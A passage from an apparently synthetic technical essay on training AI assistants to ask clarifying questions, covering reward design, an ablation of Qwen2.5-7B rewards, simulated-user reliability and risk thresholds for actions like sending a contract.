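Suppose the user wants draft C, which has a probability of 0.21, and a question about the signature raises this to 0.99. The credit is log(0.99/0.21), or about 1.55. If the user wants A, the probability rises from 0.69 to 0.99 and the credit is only 0.36, because the model would probably have chosen A anyway. If the assistant asks "Can you tell me more?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays the same and the credit is zero.

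A second reward depends on whether the model asks when it should. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It is also scored on its final answer. Li and colleagues removed the two new rewards in turn from the training of Qwen2.5-7B to see what each contributes.

| Training rewards | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked, ambiguous (%) | Asked, clear (%) |
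|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, question quality and choice to ask | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Answer and choice to ask | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Answer and question quality | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the answer barely taught the model to ask. The model never asked before this stage, and training can't reinforce questions that a model doesn't ask. BACE didn't have this problem because it started from a model that already asked. The credit for question quality also can only reinforce questions the model asks, so without the reward for choosing to ask, it barely changed how often the model asked.

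The full method still produces many needless questions. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. At the rates in the first row, 1,000 PACIFIC requests would lead to about 140 needed questions and 218 needless ones. Another model, Gemma-2-9B, would ask about 130 needed questions and only 26 needless ones after the same training. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, though the researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

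### What carries over to private records

These training tasks supply the candidates or the source material, but an assistant looking for Priya's contract has to search for it. Under BACE's rule, it would send A whenever the search returned only A, even if the search had missed C. Practising with a search tool that shows only the first match wouldn't help, because the model still couldn't tell whether there was one match or two. The model needs to practise with tools that can show other matches, and to be rewarded for using them.

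The shopping task also treats all the remaining items as equally likely, but the habits and messages recorded in a user's files can make one record far more likely than the others or show which one the user means. The twin tasks from the previous section would be good for training a model to use this evidence, and they also supply the labels that CIGAsk needs. The developer would have to keep separate tasks for the final test.

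Another weakness is that the simulated users already know the answer. In the shopping task, the customer always gives the exact value of the attribute. Zhang, Knox and Choi gave their simulated users the answer they were supposed to want, and Li and colleagues gave theirs the full meaning of the request. Li and colleagues did tell the simulated user to reject vague questions, though, so that the model couldn't get the missing fact just by asking "Can you provide more details?"

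Li and colleagues also tested an unreliable simulated user by replacing GPT-4o in that role with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which replied suitably in only one of the eight cases they checked. When the assistant asked which period the user meant, for instance, the small model said "Fiscal Year 2019" instead of the change between two quarters. Because of such wrong replies, good questions earned too little credit in training. The trained assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677.

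Simulated users in training should make mistakes, because real users do, and those mistakes should resemble real ones. The people at INRIA misremembered dates far more often than document types. An assistant trained with simulated users who did the same would learn to ask about the type of document before the month. If the simulated users were equally likely to be wrong about everything, the assistant would mainly learn to ask less.

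An assistant also needs to learn that it can stop without choosing. BACE must name an item after its third question. In one conversation with 39 candidates, ten remained after three questions, and it chose the wrong one. For Priya's contract, training should let the assistant leave the email unsent, and should score this above sending the wrong file.

Fixed rewards also teach the assistant to use one threshold for every action, which is a problem. By the earlier formula, a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking mean that an assistant should guess only if it is at least 95% sure. This is too low for sending the contract, where the threshold was 99%. An assistant that is 96% sure would send it, for an expected value of 0.60, when asking would give 0.90. The same threshold is too high for opening a file on the user's screen, where guessing was slightly better than asking even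 at 69%.

A developer could vary the penalties during training and tell the model the penalty for a mistake in each example. Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with a method called SGP, which similarly trains a model to adjust how readily it asks according to a penalty that can be changed. Supervised training on an ideal questioner's choices can teach this trade-off only if those choices change with the penalty. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, needs no such training because it calculates the value of each question from penalties the user can set, but it uses more computing each time it runs.

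### Why more reasoning has opposite effects

The evidence described earlier is mixed on whether more reasoning could be an alternative to training. Greater reasoning effort made GPT-5.4-mini ask fewer questions about public facts, but it made gpt-oss-120b more careful in the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

The two results are consistent if extra reasoning mainly leads a model to do more by itself, since only gpt-oss-120b had a second record to open. The warning that its action was permanent may also have mattered. Training may contribute to this pattern if most rewards for reasoning come from problems that models must solve without help, but neither study tested that.

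An experiment could test this explanation by swapping the conditions. Researchers would give the question-answering model a tool that lists a question's possible meanings, and give the reservation model only a note that other bookings may match, with no way to open them. Both tasks would use the same models at every level of effort and include the same warning about permanent actions. If the effect of effort depends on having something to look up, extra effort should lead to more questions in the question-answering task and have little effect in the reservation task. If the warning matters more, extra effort should make models more cautious in both.
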